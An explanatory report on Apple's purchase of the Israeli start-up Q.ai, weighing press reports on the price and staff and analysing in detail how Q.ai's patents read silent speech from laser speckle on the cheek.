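# Apple's purchase of Q.ai and the race for AI wearables

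## What Apple bought, and what is known about the deal

Q.ai is an Israeli start-up that develops ways for a device to recognize words spoken with little or no sound. Apple confirmed on 29 January 2026 that it had bought the company. At the time, Q.ai had about 100 employees, no product on sale and no revenue. Most press estimates put the price between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. Apple has paid more for only one company, the headphone maker Beats, which it bought for about $3 billion in 2014.

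The deal is part of a contest over wearable devices. Apple, Meta, Google and OpenAI are all working on earbuds, glasses or other gadgets through which people can talk to an AI assistant. Few people want to dictate a private message aloud on a crowded train, and a device that could read words from facial movements would let them do it silently. Apple has not said whether it plans to make one.

Apple said little about Q.ai's work. It said the company had worked on new uses of machine learning to help devices understand whispered speech and to improve audio in difficult surroundings, according to *Apple acquires Israeli audio AI startup Q.ai* (Nellis, 2026), a Reuters report from the day of the announcement. Johny Srouji, Apple's senior vice president of hardware technologies, praised Q.ai's "new and creative ways to use imaging and machine learning". The word "imaging" is the only hint in Apple's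 remarks that Q.ai's technology uses images of the user as well as sound.

All three founders moved to Apple with their staff. Aviad Maizels, the chief executive, earned his first degree in computer science in 1998, according to Technion's *Warm Congratulations to Aviad Maysles, a Graduate of the Faculty* (2026). He had already sold Apple his 3D-sensor company, PrimeSense, and he started Q.ai in 2022, shortly after leaving Apple, according to MacTech's *Apple scoops up Israel company working on AI for audio* (2026). Yonatan Wexler, the chief technology officer, was a senior executive at OrCam, which makes wearable cameras for people with poor sight. Avi Barliya is an AI researcher who has worked on self-driving systems and a lunar spacecraft.

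Little about Q.ai is public, so the source of each claim matters. Apple has confirmed the purchase, the work on whispered speech and the transfer of the staff. Patents and patent applications are weaker evidence, because they describe what Q.ai wanted to protect and don't prove that a device works or that Apple will build it. Nellis reports that one application covers the use of "facial skin micromovements" to detect words, identify a person and assess emotions, heart rate and breathing. The reported prices come mostly from unnamed sources, and everything about future Apple products is inference by journalists and observers. Q.ai's investors have commented under their own names, but they had just sold at a large profit.

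### Mouthing, whispering and thinking in words

Press reports about Q.ai run together several things that people do with words.

Silent speech, also called mouthed speech, is words formed with the mouth and face but without sound, as when someone mouths "let's go" to a partner across a noisy party. Whispered speech uses breath but doesn't vibrate the vocal cords, so it is quiet but audible, like a question whispered to the person in the next cinema seat. Inner speech is words that a person thinks without deliberately articulating them, such as a phone number repeated in their head.

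These differences determine what kind of sensor a device needs. A good microphone close to the mouth can pick up a whisper. Mouthed words make almost no sound, so a device has to detect them another way, such as by tracking the movement of the skin. Inner speech is even harder to detect, because a person can think a sentence without moving their face.

Apple's description of Q.ai mentions only whispers, while the patent application that Nellis describes also covers words that the user mouths. Hamid (2026), in *Celebrating Q*, printed part of the memo with which the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins had justified its investment in 2023. In it, the firm anticipated an input device "directly capturing and interpreting our thoughts". That is a claim about inner speech, or about something vaguer, and neither Apple's statement nor the patent application in Nellis's report supports it. The memo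 was a pitch for a whole category of devices, so it is poor evidence of what Q.ai had built.

### The price

Apple did not disclose the terms. Nellis's figure of about $1.6 billion comes from one person familiar with the matter. The Financial Times' *Apple buys Israeli start-up Q.AI for close to $2bn* (2026) attributes its higher figure to "people familiar with the terms". The Israeli technology site CTech estimated $1.5 billion in *We sped research that should have taken 20 years* and gave a range of $1 billion to $2 billion in *Why Apple paid billions for a company with no revenue*.

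The $2 billion figure is repeated most often, including in the headline of Entrepreneur's *Apple’s $2 Billion Startup Acquisition Is Its Biggest Since Beats*, but the repetition does not corroborate it. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) credits the same figure to the Financial Times.

The deal's rank among Apple's acquisitions does little to narrow down its price. *Making Technology Disappear*, published by GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, calls it Apple's "second-largest acquisition in its history." GV was a seller and presumably knew the price. But Apple paid $1 billion for Intel's modem business in 2019, according to CTech's review of Apple's past deals, so any price between that and the $3 billion it paid for Beats would probably rank second. The ranking is consistent with every estimate above the bottom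 of CTech's range.

Apple's accounts do not settle the matter, but they contain a possible clue. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 28 March 2026, its regular report to the US securities regulator, covers the period of the purchase. Neither the financial statements nor the notes to them mention Q.ai. The cash flow statement shows an outflow of $1,584 million for "Other" investing activities over the six months to 28 March. The same line was $154 million in Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the previous quarter, which leaves $1,430 million for January to March 2026. The same calculation gives $32 million for January to March 2025, and Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for April to June 2026 implies $196 million for that quarter.

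So Apple spent an unusually large amount of cash under that heading in the quarter when it bought Q.ai. The amount is close to the lower estimates of the price, but it may not be the price itself, because Apple does not say what the line contains. It may include other purchases, and companies normally subtract any cash that the acquired firm had in the bank. It would also leave out shares promised to employees who stay. A source who counted those shares would report a higher total than one who did not, which could explain the gap between Reuters and the Financial Times, but that is a guess.

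Apple's intangible assets, where purchased technology would normally appear on the balance sheet, can't be used to work out what it paid for Q.ai. Their gross value rose by $12.8 billion between September 2025 and March 2026, many times any estimate of the price.

### The staff and the investors' money

The disagreement about staff numbers is easier to resolve. Nellis attributes the figure of 100 to the companies themselves, and CTech also reports roughly 100. *Q.ai founders, employees share $1b from Apple exit*, published by the Israeli business newspaper Globes the day after the announcement, gives 270 and relies on PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies. The figure of 100 is better because the companies should know how many people they employ.

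The low figure for money raised also comes from PitchBook. According to that Globes article, Q.ai had raised only $25 million, in a single round in 2023 that valued it at $53.4 million and gave investors 45.8% of the shares. Three days later, Globes' *Q.ai* put the total at about $100 million, and CTech gives the same estimate. PitchBook's funding record is almost certainly incomplete, because GV says it co-led a seed round (the first outside money a start-up takes) in 2022 and invested again in the 2023 Series A, which makes at least two rounds. This does not prove the $100 million figure, for which neither outlet names a source.

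The same weakness affects the first Globes article's estimate that founders and employees would share $1 billion. The estimate seems to combine the Financial Times' price with PitchBook's shareholding data. If investors held 45.8%, everyone else held 54.2%, which would be worth $1.08 billion at a price of $2 billion. If the price was lower, or if investors held more than PitchBook recorded, the founders and staff got less. CTech's estimate that investors made roughly ten times their money is based on the larger sum raised.

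### How the company came to be for sale

Q.ai seems to have sought a buyer after struggling to raise money. Globes' second article reports that the founders tried to raise $200 million but were refused because that is a lot for a company without sales. According to Globes, they then hired an investment house to look for a buyer and soon found Apple. Globes does not identify its source for this. CTech says only that Q.ai had "explored raising additional capital" before the sale.

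Eden Shochat, a partner at the Israeli venture capital firm Aleph and a member of Q.ai's board, gave a different account in an essay that Globes quotes at length. He says the founders chose to give up their independence because Apple could put their work into devices used by billions of people. He doesn't mention the failed funding round. Both accounts can be true. A company that needs $200 million to reach the market, and cannot raise it, has good reason to prefer a buyer that already has the factories and the customers.

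Shochat's essay is also the closest thing to an eyewitness account of the technology, but it gives little detail. He wrote that Apple was not yet letting him say what Q.ai had built. He first saw a rough proof of concept that the founders had put together themselves, which he described as "Messy. Early. But there was signal." Before investing, he asked an engineer with experience in signal processing whether the design could work, and asked a former business partner how good Wexler was. Hamid quotes Wexler as later saying that the team had turned a science-fiction concept into a product in three and a half years. Globes describes the company as sold in the middle of development, so by "product" Wexler may have meant a working prototype. Nobody outside the deal has published a test of one.

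Some of the sellers were funds backed by Apple's competitors. GV put money into both rounds, and CTech also names Gradient Ventures, Google's fund for AI companies, among the backers. Globes adds Samsung Next, an investment arm of the largest rival phone maker. Alphabet therefore profited when Apple bought a technology that may compete with Google's own glasses. Globes guessed that GV's share would be $100 million to $150 million. But venture funds of this kind invest for a return, and a minority stake gives the parent company no right to the technology. Apple and Google are also partners, since Google supplies Apple with its Gemini AI models.

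### PrimeSense and Face ID

Almost every report on the deal mentions PrimeSense, because it is the one Maizels company that Apple has already turned into something people use every day.

PrimeSense made a depth sensor, which measures how far away each part of a scene is. In 2009 it released a video of the sensor tracking a person's whole skeleton in real time, which Shochat admits he took for a fake. Microsoft used the technology in Kinect, the accessory that let people play Xbox games by moving their bodies. Apple bought PrimeSense in November 2013 for about $350 million, as estimated by Globes and CTech. The technology later became a basis of Face ID, the system that unlocks an iPhone by recognising its owner's face.

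The first iPhone with Face ID, the iPhone X, went on sale almost exactly four years later, on 3 November 2017. The same interval from January 2026 would end in January 2030.

One case is a weak basis for a forecast, and the result this time could differ in either direction. PrimeSense had a finished sensor on sale inside Kinect when Apple bought it, so Apple mainly had to make the sensor small and cheap enough for a phone, whereas Q.ai had sold nothing. But Apple now has years of experience putting optical sensors into small devices, and Maizels has been through the process once.

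The comparison also involves some hindsight. Bloomberg Law says Apple acquired PrimeSense "to develop Face ID". That may be right, but in 2013 the sensor's known market was game consoles. CTech recalls that the price seemed unusually large at the time and now looks like a bargain. The precedent shows that Apple will wait years for a sensor to become useful, and that its eventual use can be very different from the original one, but it isn't evidence that Q.ai's technology works. The example is also selective, because unsuccessful purchases don't get mentioned when Apple buys something new.

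### What the technology might go into

The suggested uses all come from outside Apple. Most involve existing Apple products: the AirPods earbuds, the voice assistant Siri, and the Vision Pro headset, which shows digital images over a view of the room. Ynetnews' *Apple acquires Israeli AI startup q.ai in second deal with PrimeSense founder* drew its suggestions from patent filings, which describe head-mounted systems that shine light on the face to detect small movements. Other reports relied on industry opinion or on Apple's current product range.

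| Suggested use | Who suggested it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AirPods | CTech | Could pick up mouthed or whispered words and isolate the wearer's voice in noise |
| AirPods, Vision Pro and Siri | CTech; Ynetnews | Unnamed observers; patent filings |
| Audio products and Siri | Bloomberg Law | The outlet's own inference |
| Siri commands given by facial expression | Entrepreneur | The outlet's own inference |
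| AirPods, Vision Pro, Apple Watch and iPhone as one system | Globes | "Prevailing assumption in the industry" |
| Headphones or glasses | Financial Times | Devices shown in Q.ai's patents |

AirPods are suggested most often, and they fit best with what Apple itself said about whispers and difficult surroundings. The watch is the least supported suggestion. Globes names it as part of a combined system that would work out the user's desires and feelings, but does not explain how a device on the wrist would help to read a face. Glasses appear in the patents, but Apple had none on sale when it bought Q.ai, so using them would require a new device as well as a new sensor.

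### Why Apple might have wanted it

The Financial Times presented the purchase as an attempt to narrow the gap with Meta, Google and OpenAI, which it said were ahead of Apple in wearable devices for speaking to AI. Globes similarly described a wide gap between Apple and the other large technology companies. Neither newspaper attributes this interpretation to Apple. It makes some sense, because a private way to give instructions would be useful on any device of this sort. But if Q.ai's sensor takes as long to reach customers as PrimeSense's did, it will not improve Apple's position before about 2030, and an unfinished sensor does not make an assistant more capable in the meantime.

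CTech argued nearly the opposite. It wrote that many observers had expected Apple to buy a large, established AI company, but that Apple instead spent its money on hardware and audio, where it was already strong. Apple's statement fits this reading better than the Financial Times', as does CTech's report that Q.ai's staff were to join the hardware division under Srouji. Nellis adds that Apple had already been putting AI features into AirPods, including translation between languages in 2025. On this view, Q.ai is a way to keep AirPods ahead of cheaper earbuds.

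CTech also counts the team's talent among the reasons for the price. GV wrote that Apple buys "teams that can redefine how billions of people interact", though as a seller it had an interest in praising the team. CTech's review of past deals treats Apple's purchases of NeXT in 1996 and Beats in 2014 as mainly about people. NeXT brought Steve Jobs back to Apple, and Beats brought the music executive Jimmy Iovine.

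Apple also buys some companies openly to hire their staff. Mendes (2026), in *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers*, reported in October 2026 on Huxe, a start-up whose founders had worked on Google's AI note-taking tool, and counted it as at least the fourth AI-related deal Apple had disclosed that year. Q.ai is hard to class as a hiring deal. It had 100 people, so Apple paid $16 million per person if the price was $1.6 billion, or $20 million if it was $2 billion. Good engineers don't usually cost that much, so Apple must have put a high value on the patents and the unfinished technology. It would still have needed the people, since they were the ones who knew how to finish the technology.

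A later purchase is weak evidence against the view that Apple bought Q.ai to improve audio. AppleInsider's *Apple acquires brain imaging firm for health and accessibility features* (September 2026) reported that Apple had bought Sonera, a Californian maker of sensors that measure neural signals from outside the body. Possible uses range from monitoring muscles to controlling devices by thought. Apple may have wanted Sonera mainly for health features, and better earbud sound would not explain the purchase. But Sonera was the second company Apple had bought in a year whose sensors could let a person operate a device without touching it or speaking aloud.

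## How Q.ai's patents describe reading speech from the face

Apple's statement contained one hint that Q.ai works with images. The patents describe a small laser that lights the wearer's cheek, a sensor that films the reflections, and a neural network that turns changes in the reflections into words.

Two patents give the clearest account. US patent 11,915,705, *Facial movements wake up wearable* (2024), describes the whole process from sensing the skin to producing a finished sentence. European patent 4381475, *Detection of Silent Speech* (Maizels, Barliya and colleagues, 2026), claims the sensor itself, a device that fits on the ear, shines laser light on the face and produces speech from the reflections. The European Patent Office granted it in May 2026. Q.ai files its patents under the name Q (Cue) Ltd., including one for continuous identity checks (Maizels, Wexler and Barliya, 2024).

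A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from making. The description explains how to build the invention, often in several versions, and doesn't commit the owner to any of them. Nearly all the engineering detail about Q.ai is in its patents' descriptions.

### One silent phrase

Suppose a passenger on a quiet train wants to text a friend and silently mouths "I'm back in town." The passenger wears an ear clip with an earphone and a short arm that holds an optical sensing head beside the cheek, where a headset's microphone would be.

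Until then the device idles, taking about 20 frames a second to save its battery and checking them for facial movement that looks like the start of speech. When the lips part, it speeds up to between 100 and 200 frames a second. The main claim of the US patent covers this automatic switch, and a narrower claim covers switching at signs that the wearer intends to speak. At 20 frames a second the device checks the face only every 50 milliseconds, so it has to catch the preparation for "I'm" or it will lose part of the word.

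The sensing head projects several laser beams onto the cheek, forming an array of small spots. According to *Facial movements wake up wearable*, the head sits at least 5 mm from the skin, the field of view is at least 60° wide, and the spots cover at least 1 cm² of the face. The European claims contain the same three minimums.

These are lower limits rather than a design, because a head aimed straight at the cheek couldn't have all three values at once. From 5 mm away, a 60° field of view covers a circle about 6 mm across, or roughly a quarter of a square centimetre. The head would have to be about 1 cm away to cover 1 cm², and at 2 cm it would cover just over 4 cm², the largest area the US patent mentions. A head aimed this way would therefore probably sit one or two centimetres from the cheek. The inventors also propose putting the sensor in the stem of an earbud, where they concede it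 would be further from the skin and have a narrower view.

UploadVR's *Apple Acquired "Silent Speech" Startup Q.ai* inferred from the patents that the company uses "cameras pointed at your jaw". More precisely, the camera records laser reflections from the skin rather than an ordinary picture of the mouth. Its exposure is so short, about 1/4000 of a second, that the skin around the reflections stays black. The patent gives that exposure for daylight and a green laser. A product is unlikely to project visible green dots onto its wearer's cheek, so the figure probably comes from a laboratory set-up. A later Q.ai application, *Silent speech detection with audio feedback* (2025), suggests an infrared laser, which people can't see, and a CMOS image sensor, the type found in phone cameras.

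### Why laser light shows such small movements

Laser light is coherent, meaning its waves stay in step. Skin is rough on the scale of those waves, so each point of the lit spot scatters light in all directions. The scattered waves reinforce one another in some places and cancel out in others, producing a grainy pattern of bright and dark patches called speckle.

When the skin tilts, the pattern moves, much as sunlight reflected off a wristwatch moves across the ceiling when the wrist turns. *Event2Audio* (2025) describes a way to recover sound from vibrating objects. Its laser lights only a small spot, so small tilts shift the whole pattern across the sensor and leave its shape almost unchanged.

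A speckle grain is about λz/D wide, where λ is the wavelength of the light, z is the distance from the skin to the sensor and D is the diameter of the lit spot. *Windowed defocused photographic speckle vibration measurement* (2014) gives a formula of the same form for a camera lens, with a different constant. If the skin tilts by α radians, the pattern shifts by about 2αz, because reflected light turns through twice the angle of the surface.

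These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Q.ai. Suppose the wavelength is 850 nanometres (infrared), the distance is 2 cm, the spot is 0.5 mm across, and the skin tilts by 1 milliradian, or about 0.06 degrees.

- Grain size: 0.00085 mm × 20 mm ÷ 0.5 mm = 0.034 mm
- Shift of the pattern: 2 × 0.001 × 20 mm = 0.04 mm

One edge of the lit spot of skin rises only 0.0005 mm above the other, less than a hundredth of the width of a typical hair. The speckle pattern moves 80 times as far, or slightly more than one grain.

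Dividing the shift by the grain size gives 2αD/λ, the number of grains by which the pattern moves. The distance z cancels out because moving the sensor further away enlarges the grains and the shift by the same factor. This helps a camera with coarse pixels but doesn't change how many grains the pattern moves by.

The example leaves out the lens, whose focus affects which movements shift the speckle. *Multi-windowed defocused electronic speckle photographic system for tilt measurement* explains that when the optics focus on the surface, sideways movement shifts the speckle and tilting hardly affects it. Tilting does shift the speckle when the optics are suitably defocused. Q.ai's later application includes a lens but gives no focus setting. The general layout is sound, at least for rigid objects. In *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry* (2025), researchers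 projected a grid of laser points and measured vibrations at all of them with one defocused camera.

Cheeks are harder to measure than containers. Saying "back" drops the jaw and drags the skin sideways. If the skin slides by more than the width of the laser spot, the laser lights a different patch and the original pattern is lost. The ear clip also shakes, and a train can easily move it by 0.06 degrees. Speckle blurs towards an even grey if it moves by much more than a grain during one exposure. The very short exposure should prevent that, but the neural network still has to separate the movement caused by speech from the movement of the train.

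The basic idea is older than Q.ai. Laser Focus World's *Laser-Speckle Imaging* (2010) showed speech reconstructed from laser speckle on the face of a person 100 metres away. Zeev Zalevsky, who supplied the pictures for that report, is the first-named inventor on 12 of the 54 US patents and applications listed as references in Q.ai's US patent.

But that experiment used audible speech, which makes the skin vibrate. A camera can only follow vibrations up to half its frame rate, so at 200 frames a second it captures nothing above 100 hertz, which excludes most of the sound of a voice. Q.ai's design therefore has to rely on the slower movements that the jaw, lips and cheeks make to form words, which occur even when the speaker makes no sound.

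The inventors also write that the muscles can move the skin slightly when a person thinks of spoken words without opening the mouth. This claim is closer to the mind-reading device in Kleiner Perkins's memo than anything Apple has said, but the patent includes no measurements to support it, and the sensor would still need the skin to move.

### From images to numbers

The camera in the US patent takes roughly 1.5-million-pixel images. Sending every pixel to a phone would use too much power, so the software discards most of each image. It crops the image around the laser spots to about 18,000 pixels, then keeps only the central third of each spot's radius, which leaves about 2,000. It then drops the darkest pixels and averages the brightness of the rest.

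Each spot therefore gives one number per frame. If "I'm back in town" takes a second to mouth, each spot gives 100 to 200 numbers, which form a wavy line when plotted.

Average brightness is a surprisingly crude measure for such delicate optics, because it doesn't record how far the speckle moved or in which direction. It changes mainly as grains enter and leave the cropped area and as the skin turns towards or away from the sensor. The patent allows for other measures, including detecting specific patterns, so a finished product might well track the speckle's movement directly, as *Event2Audio* does.

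The software next splits each wavy line into a slow part and a fast part. It cuts both into overlapping windows 27 milliseconds long, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. It calculates 14 features for each window, five of which describe the shape of the signal over time. In the formulas, n is the number of samples in the window and Σ means the sum over all those samples.

| Feature | Formula | What it measures |
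|---|---|---|
| Slow power | (1/n) Σ slow[i]² | Strength of gradual movement |
| Slow average | (1/n) Σ slow[i] | Overall level of the signal |
| Fast power | (1/n) Σ fast[i]² | Strength of rapid movement |
| Fast size | (1/n) Σ abs(fast[i]) | Typical size of rapid movement |
| Zero-crossing rate | Sign changes of fast[i] per sample | How quickly the rapid part reverses |

The other nine come from a 16-point Fourier transform, which uses 16 samples to calculate how strongly the signal oscillates at each of nine frequencies.

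One second of signal holds 98 complete windows, the last starting at 970 milliseconds. Each window has 14 features, so each spot yields 1,372 numbers, calculated from at most 200 measurements. Overlapping windows normally produce some repetition, but there is a more basic problem here.

### A recipe from another sensor

A 16-point transform needs 16 samples. At 200 frames a second, a 27-millisecond window contains five or six.

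| Samples per second | Samples in a 27 ms window | Highest frequency captured | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 50 Hz | Q.ai, slowest active rate |
| 200 | 5.4 | 100 Hz | Q.ai, fastest active rate |
| 500 | 13.5 | 250 Hz | Q.ai, example in the image-processing steps |
| 1,000 | 27 | 500 Hz | Gaddy and Klein's electrodes |

Getting 16 samples from a window that short would take about 593 frames a second. The US patent mentions 500 frames a second in passing, but that is still too few, and it contradicts the patent's own summary, which puts the sampling rate below 200. Software could fill the gap with zeros, which would add no information, or interpolate extra samples between the real ones, but the patent mentions neither step.

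This is almost certainly because Q.ai took the method from research on a different sensor. In *Digital Voicing of Silent Speech* (2020), Gaddy and Klein used electromyography (EMG), which measures the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. They sampled each electrode 1,000 times a second, so their windows held 27 samples, more than enough for the transform.

The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. Both documents use the same five formulas in the same order, the same windows and the same 16-point transform, and both describe feeding the results into three layers of the same kind of neural network. Q.ai's patent also lists six places on the face to measure: the cheek above the mouth, the chin, the mid-jaw, the cheek below the mouth, the high cheek and the back of the cheek. These match six of Gaddy and Klein's eight electrode sites, again in the same order.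 The other two sites, under the chin and on the throat, would be out of view of a sensor beside the cheek.

Gaddy and Klein credit the five formulas to a 2006 paper by Jou and colleagues, so those alone would prove little. But they themselves added the Fourier transform. Q.ai's patent doesn't cite their paper, and the only research article on EMG in its reference list is a 2021 one from a school journal.

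Borrowing a published method is ordinary engineering, and the claims don't present these features as Q.ai's invention. But the method doesn't suit the new sensor. Gaddy and Klein separated the slow and fast parts of the signal at 134 hertz. Although Q.ai's patent gives no dividing line, if the company used theirs at 200 frames a second, which can only represent frequencies up to 100 hertz, the fast part would be empty and three of the five formulas would have no data. A team with Q.ai's experience would have noticed. Most likely this part of the patent records an early experiment, or gives the lawyers a plausible example, and the working prototype did something else.

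### From numbers to words

The patent describes two neural networks for two different jobs.

The simpler network is a classifier, which assigns a probability to each word or phrase on a closed list. If the list contains "next track", "pause" and "answer call", the network picks whichever fits the movement best. It can't return "I'm back in town" because that phrase isn't on the list. But choosing from a list is a much easier task, and the inventors note that a limited word set helps most when two words move the skin in similar ways.

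For a free message the passenger needs the other network, an encoder-decoder. The encoder compresses the features and reads them both forwards and backwards, so that later movements can help to interpret earlier ones. The decoder then writes the sentence one word at a time, and takes account of the words it has already written. (It can also produce phonemes, the individual sounds of a language.) During training, the software adjusts the network to make this sum as large as possible:

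Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎; θ)

Here x is the sequence of features, yᵢ is the correct word at position i, y₍<ᵢ₎ are the correct words before it, and θ are the network's adjustable weights. The network learns to give a high probability to "town" based on the cheek movements and the sentence's opening words, "I'm back in".

Those earlier words matter a great deal in silent speech. The tongue moves almost the same way for "town" and "down", and the main difference is in the vocal cords and the breath, which are inactive when someone mouths the words. "Back" and "pack" have the same problem. Suppose the cheek movements fit "town" and "down" equally well, but "town" is 50 times as likely after "I'm back in". The network should then give "town" a probability of about 98%. Context helps much less with a person's name or a password, so these would be harder for the network to recognize.

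One mistake can also lead to others, because the network trains on the correct previous words but in use has only its own guesses. If it reads "back" as "pack", it uses the wrong word to help predict the rest of the sentence.

Q.ai also proposed that, during a call, the system run ordinary speech recognition on the other person's voice and use the subject of the conversation to rule out unlikely words. If the other person has just asked "Where are you?", "town" becomes a better guess.

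### Training and calibration

The two networks need very different amounts of data. The inventors write that Q.ai gathered at least several thousand examples for the classifier. For free transcription, they give a figure of several thousand hours, from people of varying ages, genders, ethnicities and physical disabilities. That would be more than a hundred times the 18.6 hours of EMG that Gaddy and Klein had for their open-vocabulary work, all from one speaker.

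If the figure of 2,000 hours is right, Q.ai gathered the data quickly. The US patent continues an international application of 12 July 2022, and a continuation can't add new technical content, so the figure must date from then or earlier. The oldest filing in the family is from August 2021, before the company's reported founding in 2022. Ten people recording in parallel for eight hours a day could produce 2,000 hours in 25 days, or five working weeks, so the claim is feasible, but no outsider has confirmed it. The patent is also inconsistent about the classifier. One passage describes gathering thousands of examples as something a developer "should typically" do, and another describes it as something Q.ai had done.

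The software creates more training data by distorting copies of the data it already has. It blanks out moments of the signal, removes some frequencies, clips the peaks, adds random noise and changes the speed. Training on these copies should make the network more reliable when a hand brushes the cheek or the wearer speaks faster than usual.

The system also calibrates itself for each user, because faces differ and an earpiece sits a little differently each time it is put on. While the passenger talks normally, a microphone records the voice, ordinary speech recognition turns it into text, and the software pairs that text with the skin movements recorded at the same moment. It uses the pairs to adjust the network and to choose which laser spots to rely on. According to the inventors, a new user would be ready within minutes. In the related application *Speech Transcription from Facial Skin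 Movements* (2023), Q.ai also claims personal settings that reflect a user's speech disorder and a dictionary of the words the user uses.

This is a clever way to obtain labelled data without asking people to read out long lists of sentences. But the system learns from audible speech, and people move differently when they mouth words. Gaddy and Klein found that a model trained only on voiced speech did much worse on silent speech, and they had to match silent and voiced recordings of the same sentences to correct for this. Skin movements may transfer better than muscle signals, but the patent contains no test of that.

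### What comes back

The phone now has the sentence as text and can put it into a message. It can also turn the text into synthetic speech, either for someone on a call or for the passenger's own earphone.

The neural network may need the end of a sentence to identify a word, but on a live call, unlike in a text message, the other person is waiting. Q.ai's software therefore blends the possible words. If the network can't distinguish "town" from "down", the phone plays a sound between "t" and "d" and leaves the listener to work out the word. The software makes the candidate words equally long, then adds their sound waves together, weighted by probability. That might work for two similar consonants, but the patent's other example, a blend of 50% "justice", 30% "practice" and 20% "lattice", would probably just sound like a bad phone connection.

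Q.ai's 2025 application adds a feature that would play the silent words back through the earphone, so the wearer could check that the system had understood them. The target delay is less than 100 milliseconds, and preferably 25. The earlier design could not meet the shorter target, because its 27-millisecond window is already longer than that. Its encoder also reads the whole phrase backwards, so it has to wait for the phrase to end. Either Q.ai had switched to a faster network by 2025, or it was counting the delay from the moment the network produced a word, but the application doesn't make clear which.

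### Apple's own laser method

Apple was working on silent commands before it bought Q.ai, using a different laser technique. *Wearable Voice-Induced Vibration Or Silent Gesture Sensor* (2020), which grew out of a May 2019 filing, describes earbuds, headphones, glasses and headsets that detect skin movement by self-mixing interferometry. In 2025 the US patent office granted Apple a later patent on the same idea, *Wearable skin vibration or silent skin gesture detector* (number 12,320,642, according to a link published by Apfelpatient).

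In self-mixing interferometry, a tiny laser shines on the skin and some of the light bounces straight back into the laser. There it mixes with the light that the laser is still producing. Whether the two reinforce or weaken each other depends on the distance to the skin, so the laser's power rises and falls as the skin moves. Apple gives the relationship as

ΔP ∝ cos(4πL/λ)

where ΔP is the change in power, L is the distance to the skin and λ is the wavelength. The cycle repeats each time the skin moves by half a wavelength. With the 850-nanometre light of the earlier example, that is 0.000425 mm.

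Speckle also has a natural unit of half a wavelength, because the pattern shifts by one grain when one edge of the lit spot rises that far above the other. In principle, both methods can respond to movements of less than a thousandth of a millimetre, so sensitivity alone is no reason to prefer Q.ai's. Self-mixing detects skin moving towards or away from the laser at one point, while speckle mainly shows how the skin tilts and lets a single camera watch many spots.

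A self-mixing sensor can be very small because it needs no camera and its light detector can sit inside the laser chip. It also has no images to process. But each laser covers a single point, so Apple's example headphones have four sensors, aimed at places such as the jaw joint and the inside of the ear. The repeating signal is also ambiguous, since a rise in power could mean the skin has moved either nearer or further away. To resolve this, Apple raises and lowers the laser's current in a steady triangle pattern. If the skin is moving, the signal ripples at one rate while the current rises and at another while it falls, and comparing the two rates gives the skin's distance and speed.

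Outside Apple, the robotics paper *Self-Mixing Laser Interferometry* (2025) also describes the technique as sensitive to tiny vibrations without contact, and its researchers have built it into a robot's fingertip. Their work supports the physics, but results from a fingertip that touches objects are weak evidence of how well the technique would work on a moving jaw.

Apple's patent describes a much more limited ability to recognize language than Q.ai's does. Its example recordings show a signal of more than about 10 millivolts when a user speaks aloud, and clear spikes when a user moves the jaw silently. These signals show when someone is talking or moving the jaw, but not which word they are forming. To identify words, Apple suggests comparing the movement with stored commands, so that a user could, for instance, mouth the digits of a passcode. AppleInsider's coverage of the 2025 patent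 gives a simpler example, a mouth movement that means "skip track". This approach is close to Q.ai's classifier, which works from a closed list, but Apple's patent has nothing like Q.ai's encoder-decoder, which writes free text.

The European patent, which cites Apple's application as earlier work, shows the same difference between the two companies' technology. European claims often put what is already known before the words "characterized in that" and what is new after them. In Q.ai's main claim, the new part is a laser together with an array of sensors that detects speckle. Apple bought a way of watching many points at once and a decoder for whole sentences, neither of which was in its own patent.

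Apple has not dropped self-mixing. Mutlu, Cihan and colleagues (2022) patented a version for gestures in *Self-mixing interferometry-based gesture input system including a wearable or handheld device*. Apple's *Wearable device including optical sensor circuitry* (2024) describes a head-mounted device that points lasers at tissue beside the nasal passage. Apple now controls both the self-mixing and speckle methods. It could use either, or have a small self-mixing sensor detect the start of speech and turn on a speckle camera, but that combination is speculation.

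### What a patent can prove

Neither Q.ai's US patent nor its European one gives an accuracy figure. The US patent mentions word error rate (the number of words substituted, dropped or added, divided by the number said) only to explain that the software ranks places on the face by how much they reduce errors. The inventors write that their method can "reconstruct reliably" what a user articulated, but they don't say how many people tried it or whether those people were sitting still.

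The patent offices didn't test it either. An examiner checks whether an invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to a specialist and whether the description is clear enough to follow, but doesn't normally ask to see a prototype. This description passed even though it includes a Fourier transform that doesn't fit its own data.

Not all of Q.ai's patent applications have been approved. Prosecution Insights' *Using Facial Micromovements to Verify Communications Authenticity* shows that one was in its seventh round of examination in April 2026, and the examiner still considered the idea obvious. But Patent Leaderboard's *Yonatan Wexler* lists six Q (Cue) patents issued to Wexler in 2025, including one for an earbud that detects facial movement and one for a wearable that suppresses other people's voices.

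Q.ai's patents are so broad that they are a poor guide to any product. They cover ear clips, glasses and phones, with optional electrodes on the nose and temples, and one passage includes microwaves and ultrasound as well as light. A company files patents this broad to block competitors, whichever design it means to build. The patents are good evidence, though, that Q.ai's engineers took laser speckle seriously and had thought through a complete system.

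## How well silent speech systems work in tests

Q.ai has published no accuracy figures, so the best guide to what its technology might achieve is the performance of other silent speech interfaces, which turn silent speech into text, commands or a synthetic voice. Several of them recognize commands from a short list more than nine times out of ten. Free dictation is much harder, and even the best systems get about one word in eight wrong in laboratory tests with a single speaker whose recordings also trained the system.

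### Counting errors

Researchers usually score dictation by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, dropped and added, and N is the number of words actually said. If a passenger mouths "I'm back in town" and the phone writes "I'm packing town", it has replaced "back" with "packing" and dropped "in". That makes two errors in four words, an error rate of 50%. The rate can go above 100% because a system can add any number of words that nobody said. All words count equally, so dropping "the" raises the rate as much as dropping "not".

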